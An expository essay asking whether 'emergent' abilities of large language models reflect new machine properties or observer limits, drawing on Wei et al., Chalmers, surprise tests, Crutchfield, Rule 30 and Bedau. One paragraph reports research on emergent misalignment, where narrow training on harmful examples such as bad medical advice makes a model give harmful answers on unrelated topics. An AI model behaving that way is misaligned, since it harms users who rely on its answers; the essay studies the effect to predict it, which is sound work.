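# Is emergent behaviour in large language models a new property of the machine or a limit of the human observer?

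## The two explanations and what "emergent" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Researchers call some of a model's behaviour "emergent", usually when nobody programmed it and few people expected it. One possible explanation is that the people observing the model don't know enough or reason well enough to understand the machine. The other is that the machine has acquired a property that smaller or earlier machines lacked.

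For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, as it wrote rhyming verse. The model produces one word at a time, so it could in principle choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. The study found that it planned ahead. Before starting a line, the model had already activated possible rhyming words, and it then wrote the line to end with one of them. Anthropic reported that the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

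The first explanation has to account for the researchers' mistaken expectation, which not everybody shared. In a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor to the work wrote that many researchers already thought good next-word prediction takes much more than attention to the next word. The comment gives a small example: when someone asks Claude what to call a person who studies the stars, it answers "An astronomer", and it needs the noun ready to choose "An" over "A". The second explanation has to account for what happens inside the model, where the rhyme words are active before the line exists, regardless of what anybody expected.

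### Basic terms

*Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) quotes a textbook definition of a language model as any model that assigns probabilities to upcoming words. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. There is no agreed threshold for calling a model "large". Rogers and Luccioni suggest measuring the amount of training text rather than the size of the model, and propose a minimum of a billion tokens for English.

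A model's parameters are the numbers that determine which probabilities it assigns. Current models have billions or trillions of them. They start out random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. Developers write the algorithm and choose the data, but they don't program in rules of grammar or a method of addition. They find out what a finished model can do by testing it, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

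The first and broadest stage of training, on general text, is pre-training. The pre-training loss is the model's average error at predicting the next token. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lower is better.

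Scale means the size of a model in parameters, training data and training computation. Researchers count the computation in FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. As scale grows, the loss falls along smooth curves called "scaling laws". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that these laws hold across more than seven orders of magnitude.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores do not always change as smoothly as the loss, and this difference started the argument about emergence. Many benchmarks rely on in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, the tester might give three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word on its own.

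### The definition by scale

Most later papers use the definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability directly by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a chart of score against scale, the scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance.

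Three-digit addition is a standard example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a model with 6 billion parameters that gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion that gets 8%, and one with 175 billion that gets 80%.

The first half of the definition concerns only machines. Anyone could check it by testing a small model and a large one, without knowing what people had expected. The remark about extrapolation brings in an observer, meaning the person, research community or forecasting method that predicts or explains the model. Wei and colleagues join the two with "thus", but the second follows from the first only for a forecaster who has only the small models' benchmark scores. A forecaster with a finer measure or a theory of the task might do better, and this possibility is the starting point for critics who blame the apparent jumps on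 the choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the definition by scale, with a note that the suddenness is in dispute.

Wei and colleagues recount a case that illustrates both explanations. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed. So the larger model had an ability that the smaller ones lacked, and GPT-3's developers had misjudged what it would take to produce it.

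An ability that is "not present in smaller models" may also stop counting as emergent at a given size once somebody trains a smaller model well. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which two models of 137 and 175 billion parameters score near chance while a version of PaLM with 62 billion scores above it, perhaps because of better data. An early study found that training on written instructions helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

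The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, imagines a world in which laboratories had only built very large models. Nobody there could call an ability emergent by this definition, because nobody would have seen a small model without it, but the ability would still exist and have causes. Havlík also quotes a reader, Joshua Kimrey, who asked Wei and colleagues how he could tell an emergent ability from "simply a surprising model behaviour".

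### Other uses of the word

Rogers and Luccioni found at least four meanings of "emergent" in the literature on language models, and they split one of them into two stricter ones. Only some of these meanings refer to an observer.

| A property is emergent if … | Is an observer part of the definition? | Rogers and Luccioni's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the model shows it without explicit training for it | No | It has two readings, given in the last two rows |
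| the model learned it from the pre-training data | No | "Learned" would do as well |
| smaller models lack it and larger models have it | No, until one adds the remark about extrapolation | Smaller models can sometimes do it too, and larger ones may simply absorb more test-like data |
| it appears sharply and unpredictably | Yes, in "unpredictably" | The sharpness may come from the scoring, or from too few model sizes |
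| the training data held nothing that could teach it | No | Nobody has shown a case, and no method exists for showing one |
| the developers were unaware of it, even if the data taught it | Yes | It turns training into a costly way to learn what is on the Web |

Rogers and Luccioni illustrate the first row with a 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, which describes GPT-3's in-context learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". An ability can meet the first condition without the second. Once GPT-3 had shown in-context learning, developers could expect it of the next model without training for it specifically.

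Chess is their example for the last row. People were surprised that ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking chess moves, though many were illegal. The Web holds a vast number of chess transcripts, so anyone who knew what was in the training data would have expected this.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the media also commonly use "emergent" for in-context learning itself and for anything else that develops implicitly during pre-training. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases where a successful model has also formed new, simpler internal representations. Their definition does not depend on human expectations.

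### The gap view and the novelty view

The two explanations can now have exact statements.

- **The gap view:** "emergent" model behaviour is best explained by what human observers cannot know, compute or understand.
- **The novelty view:** "emergent" model behaviour is best explained by properties that are new in the machine itself.

Havlík openly defends the novelty view. He argues that neural networks have "genuine emergent properties" of the kind found in physics, chemistry and biology, because an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network and not to any single unit. Much of his case, though, rests on the claim that there is no analytical route from the behaviour of each unit to the abilities of the whole. A defender of the gap view could accept that claim and count it as a fact about the limits of analysis. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is more tentative,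 and allows only that models may have "discovered emergent mechanisms" that deserve a higher-level description.

The gap view appears to have no single defender under this wording. Sun, in *The Layered Ontology of Models, Resolving the Epistemological Crisis of AI*, comes near it with a "widening gap between human design intent" and what models do, but that gap separates a plan from its result, and a designer of unlimited intelligence could still have one. Different authors hold different parts of the gap view, and the parts vary a good deal in strength:

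- (a) "Emergent" only means "surprising to us".
- (b) Our limits explain why we were surprised.
- (c) Nothing in the machine is new.

Claim (a) is about how people use the word "emergent", and few propose it as a good definition. Rogers and Luccioni report other people's "developers were unaware" usage to criticise it, and Krakauer and colleagues treat unexpectedness to a human observer as a colloquial sense that science should avoid.

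Claim (b) has more supporters. CSET writes that unexpected abilities are neither magical nor inexplicable, and that "we just have limited ability to predict them". James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gave Communications of the ACM an example of such a limit, saying that the training data covered far more than anyone had realised.

A recent experiment supports (b) for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked whether the original model already holds the information needed to predict where the harm will spread. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's representation of the prompt and its average representation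 of the training examples. After the harmful training, another model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get higher scores. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

The effect may be smaller than it appears. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within bins of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, and they reported the best-performing layer of each network, although the pattern held across many layers. The measurement predicts which prompts will draw the worst answers once somebody has decided to run the harmful training. It is less clear whether anyone could have used it to foresee the whole phenomenon before its accidental discovery. Still, a good part of what looked mysterious was predictable from information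 nobody had thought to use.

Mario Antoine Aoun defends (c) outright in *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM, January 2024). He first argues that the charts by Wei and colleagues make gradual gains look sudden because they plot scale on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters looks no wider than the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The addition scores given earlier support this. They rose by about 1 percentage point per billion parameters between 6 and 13 billion, and by less than half a point per billion between 13 and 175 billion. But this doesn't settle whether the ability is new, since a new ability can also develop gradually.

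His second argument does concern the inside of the machine. He says larger models are trained on more data, which includes more sums. But Wei and colleagues point out that many model families, including GPT-3, use the same number of training examples at every size. The larger GPT-3 models may have retained more from the same amount of data.

Others state (c) loosely or stop short of it. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) summarised the work on measurement as showing that models are "not greater than the sum of their parts", a much bigger claim than one about how to score a test. Krakauer and colleagues hold that learning, inference and compression adequately describe most of what people call emergent in language models, but allow that there may be real cases.

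### Which claims conflict

Claims (a) and (b) are both compatible with the novelty view. The word "emergent" can mark a surprise, as in (a), even when a new property of the model caused that surprise. As for (b), the researchers' assumptions explain why they expected no planning in the rhyme case, but no fact about the researchers can explain why the model had rhyme words ready before it wrote the line, because it would have written the same line with nobody watching.

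A property can be new even if a better-informed observer could have predicted it. People who infer (c) from (b) assume the opposite without saying so. Anyone can predict that water will freeze at 0 °C, but ice still has a rigidity that liquid water lacks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar case in neural networks. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes its input in a stack of layers, and the paper describes a retrieval task that no transformer can solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Someone who knows that minimum can predict which networks are too shallow, but a deep enough network can still learn a circuit that a shallower one cannot. The task is artificial, and the paper presents it only as a possible explanation of what happens in large models, but one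 counterexample is enough to refute the assumption.

The chess moves are the reverse case, because they were surprising but required only ordinary learning from data that people had overlooked. Surprise and novelty are therefore independent, and only (c) contradicts the novelty view.

Benchmark scores cannot show whether (c) is true. Aoun predicted that a model would fail on 126541478975317 + 97631257998631, because such a sum is unlikely to occur in any training text. Failure would be equally consistent with a model that had only stored sums and one that had learned a way of adding but mixed up digit positions in long numbers. The two models could also get the same score on three-digit sums.

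## Emergence as the observer's surprise

If scores cannot show what is inside a model, one response is to treat emergence as a fact about the observer. This form of the gap view is older than large language models. People who worked on cellular automata, small neural networks and simulated animals debated the same question, and some concluded that an emergent behaviour is roughly one that surprises somebody who knows how the system works.

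### Chalmers on emergence

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote an early statement of this idea as a graduate student, in a note to an internet discussion group called *Thoughts on emergence* (Chalmers, 1990). He looked for a meaning of the word between two extremes. At one extreme, a property is emergent if nobody could deduce it from the low-level facts, however clever they were. Chalmers saw hardly any evidence for such properties, except perhaps consciousness. At the other extreme, a property is emergent if a whole has it and none of the parts do. Filing cabinets and decks of cards have properties of this kind.

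Chalmers's examples included the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. The grid forms complex patterns that the rules don't describe. Another example, from Douglas Hofstadter, was a computer system that overloads at around 35 users, although no designer wrote 35 into it. In both cases someone could deduce the behaviour from the low-level facts, perhaps with great difficulty. So Chalmers proposed that "Emergence is a psychological property". Whether we call something emergent depends partly on how interesting we find it and partly on how hard it is for us to deduce. He defined emergent properties as interesting, non-obvious consequences of low-level properties.

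Chalmers was dissatisfied with this definition almost at once. The behaviour of a program in COBOL, an old business programming language, is also a non-obvious consequence of what the circuits do, but calling it emergent feels wrong. Chalmers thought this was because a programmer had put the complexity there. He therefore proposed defining emergence instead as complex and interesting function that results from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways, as in the Game of Life or a neural network. A broader version covers any interesting property that was not among the designer's goals.

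The change matters because the way a machine's parts fit together does not depend on who is looking. Chalmers still called simplicity and interest psychological concepts, "at least for now". A mathematical measure of complexity might replace them, though he suspected that the obvious candidate was too crude. So in the same note, he called emergence psychological but also began to treat it as a property of the system again.

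Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, a workshop paper that reprints most of the note, separates two concepts:

- A high-level phenomenon is weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected, given the principles that govern the low level.
- It is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce those truths from the low-level truths, even in principle.

A glider, a small pattern that travels across the Game of Life, is weakly emergent. Someone who has only read the rules may well not expect it, but anyone can deduce it by applying them to the starting position. Weak emergence in Chalmers's sense requires an observer with expectations. Mark Bedau, another philosopher, uses the same term but rejects surprise as a criterion. Even a being with unlimited powers of reasoning could not deduce a strongly emergent phenomenon from the underlying facts, and consciousness is the only clear case Chalmers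 accepts.

### The design, observation and surprise test

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for emergence based on surprise. Artificial life is the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations, robots and other artificial systems, and they thought its researchers used "emergent" far too freely. They quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had asked whether such surprises come from a shortcoming in somebody's analysis of the parts or from something else. People now ask a very similar question about language models.

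The test has three clauses:

1. Design: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. Observation: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the behaviour of the whole running system, in a different language L2.
3. Surprise: the causal link between what L1 describes and what L2 describes is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

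The designer and the observer may be the same person. If all three clauses hold, the behaviour is emergent.

Langton's ant is an easy case. A simulated ant moves one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. On a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. These two rules are the whole design in L1. Over tens of thousands of moves, an observer sees the ant build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. "Highway" is a word of L2, and nothing in the two rules suggests one. Ronald and colleagues count the highway as emergent.

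Because people are easily surprised, Ronald and colleagues require more than a moment of astonishment. They ask how quickly the surprise fades, by which they mean how much work the observer needs to get from L1 to L2. They don't consider a robot's wall-following emergent, because it combines two simpler behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and anyone who knows about both can readily work out the result. Luc Steels, who had described the robot, called its wall-following emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses the category "equal distance from the wall". They disagreed because Steels was asking which concepts we need to describe the behaviour, while Ronald and colleagues were asking how obvious it is.

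Whether a behaviour is judged emergent can also change over time. In 1987 a program made simulated birds flock by having each one avoid crowding its neighbours, match their heading and stay near them. Ronald and colleagues say that the flocking was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared. Although the three rules had not changed, they say that one could deny this by the time they wrote, because computer graphics had made the technique commonplace.

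The flocking case also shows a problem with the test. Surprise can fade because people learn to derive the flock from the rules, or because they have seen a lot of flocks. An animator who uses the program every day will expect a flock without being able to explain why the rules produce one. The stated criterion is about understanding, but the reason given for no longer calling flocking emergent has more to do with habit.

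Neural networks pass the test, according to two of its inventors, Ronald and Sipper. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* and again in *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), they applied it to classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs such as handwritten letters into fixed classes. L1 describes the artificial neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. L2 describes which inputs the network puts in which class. The observer is surprised that the network correctly sorts handwriting that was not in its training data. In the earlier paper he cannot fully explain this, and *Surprise versus unsurprise* adds that he cannot predict it "without exact computation".

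Ronald and Sipper illustrate the point with an invented story about an engineer who builds a face scanner for a city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at the entrance. The engineer works out that the lighting is different, which is an explanation in L2. She has no explanation in L1, in terms of neurons and connections, and can only retrain the network on location. Ronald and Sipper add that a designer who thinks hard about a neural network is surprised even when it works. They call this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer fully expects the network to succeed but still can't say how it does. They expect the surprise to fade as engineers gain experience, perhaps over years.

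### Applying the test to a language model

The design clause is harder to apply to a language model than to the ant, because the model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", in the words of CSET. If L1 includes only what the developers designed, namely the network's structure and its training algorithm, even a perfect reasoner could not work out what the model will do, because the training text is missing. Ronald and Sipper's treatment of classifiers suggests a broader L1 that includes the parameters, even though an algorithm chose them. The model's probabilities for the next token can then be calculated from the parameters and a prompt, but no person could follow billions of numbers through the calculation.

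The observation clause requires an observer who is fully aware of the design. If the training text is part of the design, people who were surprised by ChatGPT's chess moves don't qualify, because they had overlooked the chess games in that text. If the developer of a commercial model keeps its data and parameters secret, hardly anyone outside the company could qualify.

Krakauer and colleagues note that many people did not expect training on next-word prediction to produce correct syntax, computer code and factual recall. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) opens with a puzzle in which models had to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models produced nonsense, models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. One researcher told the magazine that he was surprised "despite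 trying to expect surprises".

Some of this surprise faded quickly. A year later, Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reported a study suggesting that the same kind of ability develops gradually and predictably, depending on how it is measured. But predicting when a score will rise doesn't explain the link between L1 and L2, which is the subject of the third clause. An engineer can confidently expect the next model to solve emoji puzzles without knowing how its parameters do it.

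So a language model probably passes the test for most of its abilities, as the classifiers do. Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a more awkward case. When researchers traced the planning inside the model, they narrowed the gap between L1 and L2 a little. By the standards of the test, this made planning less emergent, although the model had not changed. That is less strange if emergence is a relation between a model and what people know about it than if it is a property of the model. Sipper's (2013) *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"* also accepts the description of the test as an "epistemological approach", meaning one about knowledge.

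### Surprise in bits

The test leaves "surprised" to the observer's judgement. Information theory has a measure that does not. If an observer gave an outcome probability p before it happened, the surprise is

s = −log₂ p,

measured in bits. An outcome that the observer was sure of carries 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one more. The pre-training loss uses the same formula with natural logarithms, but there the model is predicting text, and here a person is predicting the model.

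Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether a new model will solve a particular emoji puzzle. Ana gives success a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/64. The model solves the puzzle. Ana's surprise is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, and Ben's is −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits. The model, its computation and its answer were the same for both, so the 5-bit difference comes entirely from their forecasts.

But suppose Ben had also given an older model a 1/64 chance, and it failed. His surprise at the failure would be −log₂(63/64), or about 0.02 bits, compared with 6 bits for the newer model. He expected the same of both, so this time the difference is due to the models. The number of bits depends on both the observer and the machine, and whichever one we vary seems responsible for the difference.

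Over many puzzles, we can also measure how much of Ben's surprise comes from his own mistake. If the new model solves half of them, Ana's average surprise is 1 bit per puzzle and Ben's is about 3. Ben could remove the extra 2 bits by adopting Ana's forecast. Neither of them could get below 1 bit without knowing something about which puzzles the model will solve. Someone who could run the model in advance would know which ones it would solve, so even that last bit of surprise could be removed.

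Bits do not capture everything Chalmers or Ronald and colleagues meant by emergence. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses carries 20 bits, but nobody would call it emergent, because nobody finds it interesting. An engineer who is certain that a model will succeed gets 0 bits from its success, even if she can't explain it. If nobody thought of an outcome, there is no forecast to put into the formula. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who see emergence as a departure from their own model of a system should write down their expectations first, which would at least keep them from inventing a forecast afterwards.

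### Does it follow that emergence is not in the machine?

The case of Ana and Ben seems to support a short argument for the gap view:

1. A behaviour is emergent exactly when it surprises the observer.
2. Whether it surprises the observer can change while the machine stays the same.
3. Nothing that is really in the machine can change while the machine stays the same.
4. Therefore, emergence is not in the machine.

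Surprise clearly varies with the observer. Flocking stopped surprising people while its rules stayed the same, and two forecasters can disagree by any number of bits. But most people who read the ant's two rules will not foresee that it builds a highway, while most people who hear about the robot's two behaviours will foresee that it follows walls. This suggests that surprise also depends on the system being observed.

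Some properties, like the number of parameters, belong to the machine alone, while others are relations that depend on both sides. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, so whether a given piece is poisonous depends on who eats it, but it would be odd to conclude that the poison is not in the chocolate. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, treat emergence as this kind of relation, defining it through complexity and detection and stating explicitly what the observer contributes. A detector that works properly still needs something to detect, so emergence's dependence on an observer shows at most that it isn't in the machine *alone*.

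The weakest step is equating emergence with surprise, because people who define emergence differently can reject it. Wei and colleagues define it by comparing small models with large ones, and Steels by whether we need new concepts. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, calls a thing emergent if it depends on its material parts at each moment but is distinct from them and has causal powers of its own. None of these definitions requires surprise, so a flock could meet Steels's condition even for an animator who stopped being surprised by flocks years ago.

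Another objection applies even if we accept the definition and the conclusion, which is that a real feature of the system may cause the surprise. In the story of the face scanner, an engineer who knew about the lighting problem would not have been surprised by the 2.3%, but the scanner would still have failed because of how the network had learned to recognise faces. Similarly, Chalmers pointed to how a neural network and a COBOL program are organised to explain why the network strikes us as more emergent.

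A defender of the gap view can reply that a feature can be real without being new, as the chess moves showed. This seems right. A large surprise is good evidence that the machine differs from what the observer believed about it, but Ben's 6 bits of surprise could come from a new ability in the machine or from a mistake he had always made about machines.

### Does the word explain anything?

A different complaint is that "emergence" sounds like an explanation but isn't one. In *The Futility of Emergence*, a widely discussed post, the AI and rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) starts from the usual definition of emergence as high-level behaviour arising from the interaction of many low-level elements. He argues that this definition fits everything larger than a quark, so learning that intelligence is emergent gives us no new predictions about minds, only the feeling of having learned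 something.

He doesn't object to saying that one thing arises from another. He accepts "Chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, according to quantum electrodynamics" because it refers to a specific model that people can check. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether anything is lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and he thinks we know as much as before.

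If we delete "emergent" from "writing code is an emergent ability of large language models", what we lose depends on what the speaker meant. If they meant emergence by scale, we lose the claim that smaller models can't write code, which anyone could test. If they meant surprise, we lose a fact about what people expected. Neither meaning explains *how* a model writes code. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore right about "emergence" as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the word is always empty as a description.

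*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, by the LessWrong user DragonGod, defends "emergence" as a description. Calling a property emergent, DragonGod argues, means claiming that it comes from the interaction of the parts and that no part has it to any degree. Evidence could refute such a claim. If a single neuron turned out to be slightly conscious, for example, consciousness would not be an emergent property of the brain. DragonGod compares this to telling a programmer that a sorting algorithm is recursive, meaning that it applies itself to smaller pieces of the problem. The programmer couldn't write the algorithm from that alone, but could rule out many alternatives.

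The definition is clear, but it covers too much. A commenter on the reply pointed out that having a mass of more than a kilogram would then be an emergent property of a brain, and running Microsoft Windows an emergent property of a computer. Chalmers had set aside the same definition in 1990 because of the filing cabinets. It is no more useful for language models, because no single parameter can add three-digit numbers. Addition would therefore be emergent in every model that can do it, whatever the model's size and however well people understood it.

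A commenter on *Is Emergence Magic?*, a later reply to Yudkowsky, argues that he attacked confused versions of the idea and ignored its leading proponents. As evidence, the commenter cites an exchange in which somebody offered superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence, and Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity was one too, and that this was the problem. In a 2009 comment, Yudkowsky defended his position by saying that everybody who tells him emergence has a useful meaning gives him a different one.

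### Gaps in explanation and gaps in reality

The philosopher John Heil takes the disagreement over meanings more seriously. In his October 2025 article *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, he compares emergence with causation. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, but they can all point to the same examples of it. Competing accounts of emergence, he says, seem to be about entirely different phenomena. For many scientists, emergence means only that they can't predict or explain one set of facts from what they know about another. According to the article's editorial introduction, talk of emergence ends up "mistaking gaps in explanation for gaps in reality".

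This is a good objection to arguments for the novelty view that rely, as Havlík's largely does, on the lack of an analytical way to derive a network's abilities from its units. Our failure to explain an ability is no evidence of anything new in the machine, but it doesn't rule it out either.

Heil's target is also more ambitious than the novelty view needs to be. Wilson's theory, which he had already criticised in an academic paper, *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023), claims that some wholes are distinct from their parts and have causal powers of their own. In a passage of the 2025 article quoted by Mind Matters' *Is "emergence" — materialism's bandaid — bad science?*, he says that sceptics about emergence accept that a complex system has new kinds of characteristics, and powers that its individual parts lack. They deny only that these are anything "over and above" the parts, organised as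 they are. A defender of the novelty view can likewise say that a language model's ability to plan a rhyme is nothing over and above billions of parameters in a particular arrangement, and that a smaller model may not have that arrangement.

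## Limits of knowledge, theory and computation

Heil's warning about gaps in explanation does not specify what such a gap consists of. The gap view covers whatever observers cannot know, compute or understand, and these are separate problems. An engineer who fails to predict what a language model will do may lack information, because the developer keeps the training data secret. She may have the data and every parameter but lack a theory, meaning concepts that connect billions of numbers with something like writing verse. Or she may know how to work out the answer but be unable to finish the computation, which would take her a thousand years by hand.

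| What the observer lacks | Example | Remedy | Peculiar to humans? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Unpublished parameters or training data | Access, or better measurement | No. A computer without the data is no better off |
| Theory | All the parameters, but no concepts that organise them | A new concept or a new kind of model | Partly. People find some concepts easier than others, but every reasoner starts from some assumptions |
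| Computation | A known procedure with too many steps | More time, a faster machine, or a shortcut if one exists | Slowness is. The absence of a shortcut is not |

The people who were surprised by ChatGPT's chess moves lacked information. The engineer with the face scanner still lacked a theory after she learned about the lighting. Seeing the strength of every connection in the scanner's network would not have helped her understand its behaviour.

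### Order and randomness depend on the observer

In *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), the physicist James Crutchfield argued that what an observer counts as ordered, random or complex depends directly on how much data, memory and time it has. His observers include any agent, human or not, that builds models from measurements.

One of Crutchfield's examples is deterministic chaos, in which laws with no element of chance produce behaviour that looks random. Suppose that any error in measuring a system doubles at every step. An observer who measures the starting point to one part in a million will be unable to predict the system's state after about 20 steps, because the error will have grown roughly a millionfold (2²⁰). An instrument a thousand times more precise would add only about ten steps. Crutchfield attributes the apparent disorder jointly to the system and to the observer's limits.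 The system matters because the same observer, with the same instrument, could predict the motion of a slow pendulum for a long time.

Crutchfield thought that how observers organise their resources matters even more than how much they have. In another of his examples, a source with two hidden states emits a stream of symbols, and the observer sees only the symbols. Describing the stream with a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them takes an infinitely long list, but if the observer adds a counter, which keeps a running number, a single state is enough. Without the counter, more data would only have made the list longer. Crutchfield calls a change like adding the counter the "innovation" of a new class of models. He says it happens when an observer's resources can no longer support the old models, which have often become patchworks of special cases.

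### The glider and Rule 30

Cellular automata are useful for separating a missing theory from missing computation, because nothing about them is hidden. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next generation. The glider is a pattern of five live cells, shown here as # signs. Four applications of the rule give:

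```
gen 0    gen 1    gen 2    gen 3    gen 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Generation 4 has the same shape as generation 0, one cell further down and one cell further right. Because the rule is the same everywhere, the glider repeats this move every four generations for ever if the rest of the grid is empty. After 4,000,000 generations, it will be 1,000,000 cells further down and 1,000,000 further right. Somebody who knows only the rule has to apply it four million times to find this out, while somebody who has noticed the glider can divide by four. The concept of a glider replaces almost all of the computation without adding any information.

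Rule 30 runs on a single row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. Starting from one black cell, with black written as 1 and the outer white cells left out, the first six rows are:

```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
11011110111
```

The centre column of the cellular automaton Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Stephen Wolfram, who made the rule famous, has looked for a pattern in the column for decades. In *A New Kind of Science*, he counted 500,768 black cells in the first million and found no repetition. He wrote that he would be amazed if the column ever repeated, but that he knew of no proof that it never does. The nearest result is by Erica Jen, who proved, according to MathWorld, that the pairs of colours in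 two adjacent columns never settle into a repeating cycle.

Finding the centre cell in row n directly takes about n² cell updates, or about a trillion for row one million. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram asked whether there is a shortcut, in particular one whose steps grow more slowly than n. He offered $10,000 for the answer, and $10,000 each for proving whether the centre column ever repeats and whether it has equal shares of black and white. Elementary CA Zoo, an anonymous reference site, lists all three questions as unproven. Even a proof that the work must grow at least in proportion to n would not rule out a method much faster than n².

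Other parts of the same triangle do have shortcuts. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) proves that the diagonals near the right edge form nested patterns, and follows the outermost 121 down to row 2⁴⁰, more than a trillion rows from the top. On the left side, each diagonal eventually repeats. The centre column crosses a new diagonal at every row, so knowing how one diagonal repeats isn't enough to work out the column's next cell.

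A computer performs the same trillion updates a person would, only much faster. People may not have found the right concept yet, in which case the centre column will turn out to be like the glider. Wolfram's own history with the rule is a reason for caution. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, he recalls that what the rule did "just didn't fit into my previous way of thinking", so he did not take in what he was seeing. He had the rule but lacked the concept he later called computational irreducibility, which is that for some systems there is no quicker way to the outcome than to go through the steps.

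### Bedau's weak emergence

Mark Bedau defined a kind of emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997) and developed the definition in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. He calls a property of a whole system S weakly emergent if it is "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation". The micro facts are the states and positions of all the parts, the rules they follow, and anything that enters from outside. Simulation means working through what every part does at every step, so there is no shortcut for deriving a weakly emergent property.

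Bedau's definition of weak emergence, unlike Chalmers's, doesn't require surprise. The position of a glider in the Game of Life after four million generations may be unexpected, but it isn't weakly emergent, because dividing the number of generations by four gives the number of cells the glider has moved diagonally.

Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. It expands irregularly, scattering debris and gliders, and nobody can tell from its shape whether it will grow for ever. Bedau says the only way to find out is to run it. After 1,103 generations it settles into a collection of still and blinking patterns that fits into 51 by 109 cells. He contrasts this with a rule he calls Spreading Life, under which any cell next to a live one comes alive and never dies, so anyone can see at once that the same five cells would grow for ever.

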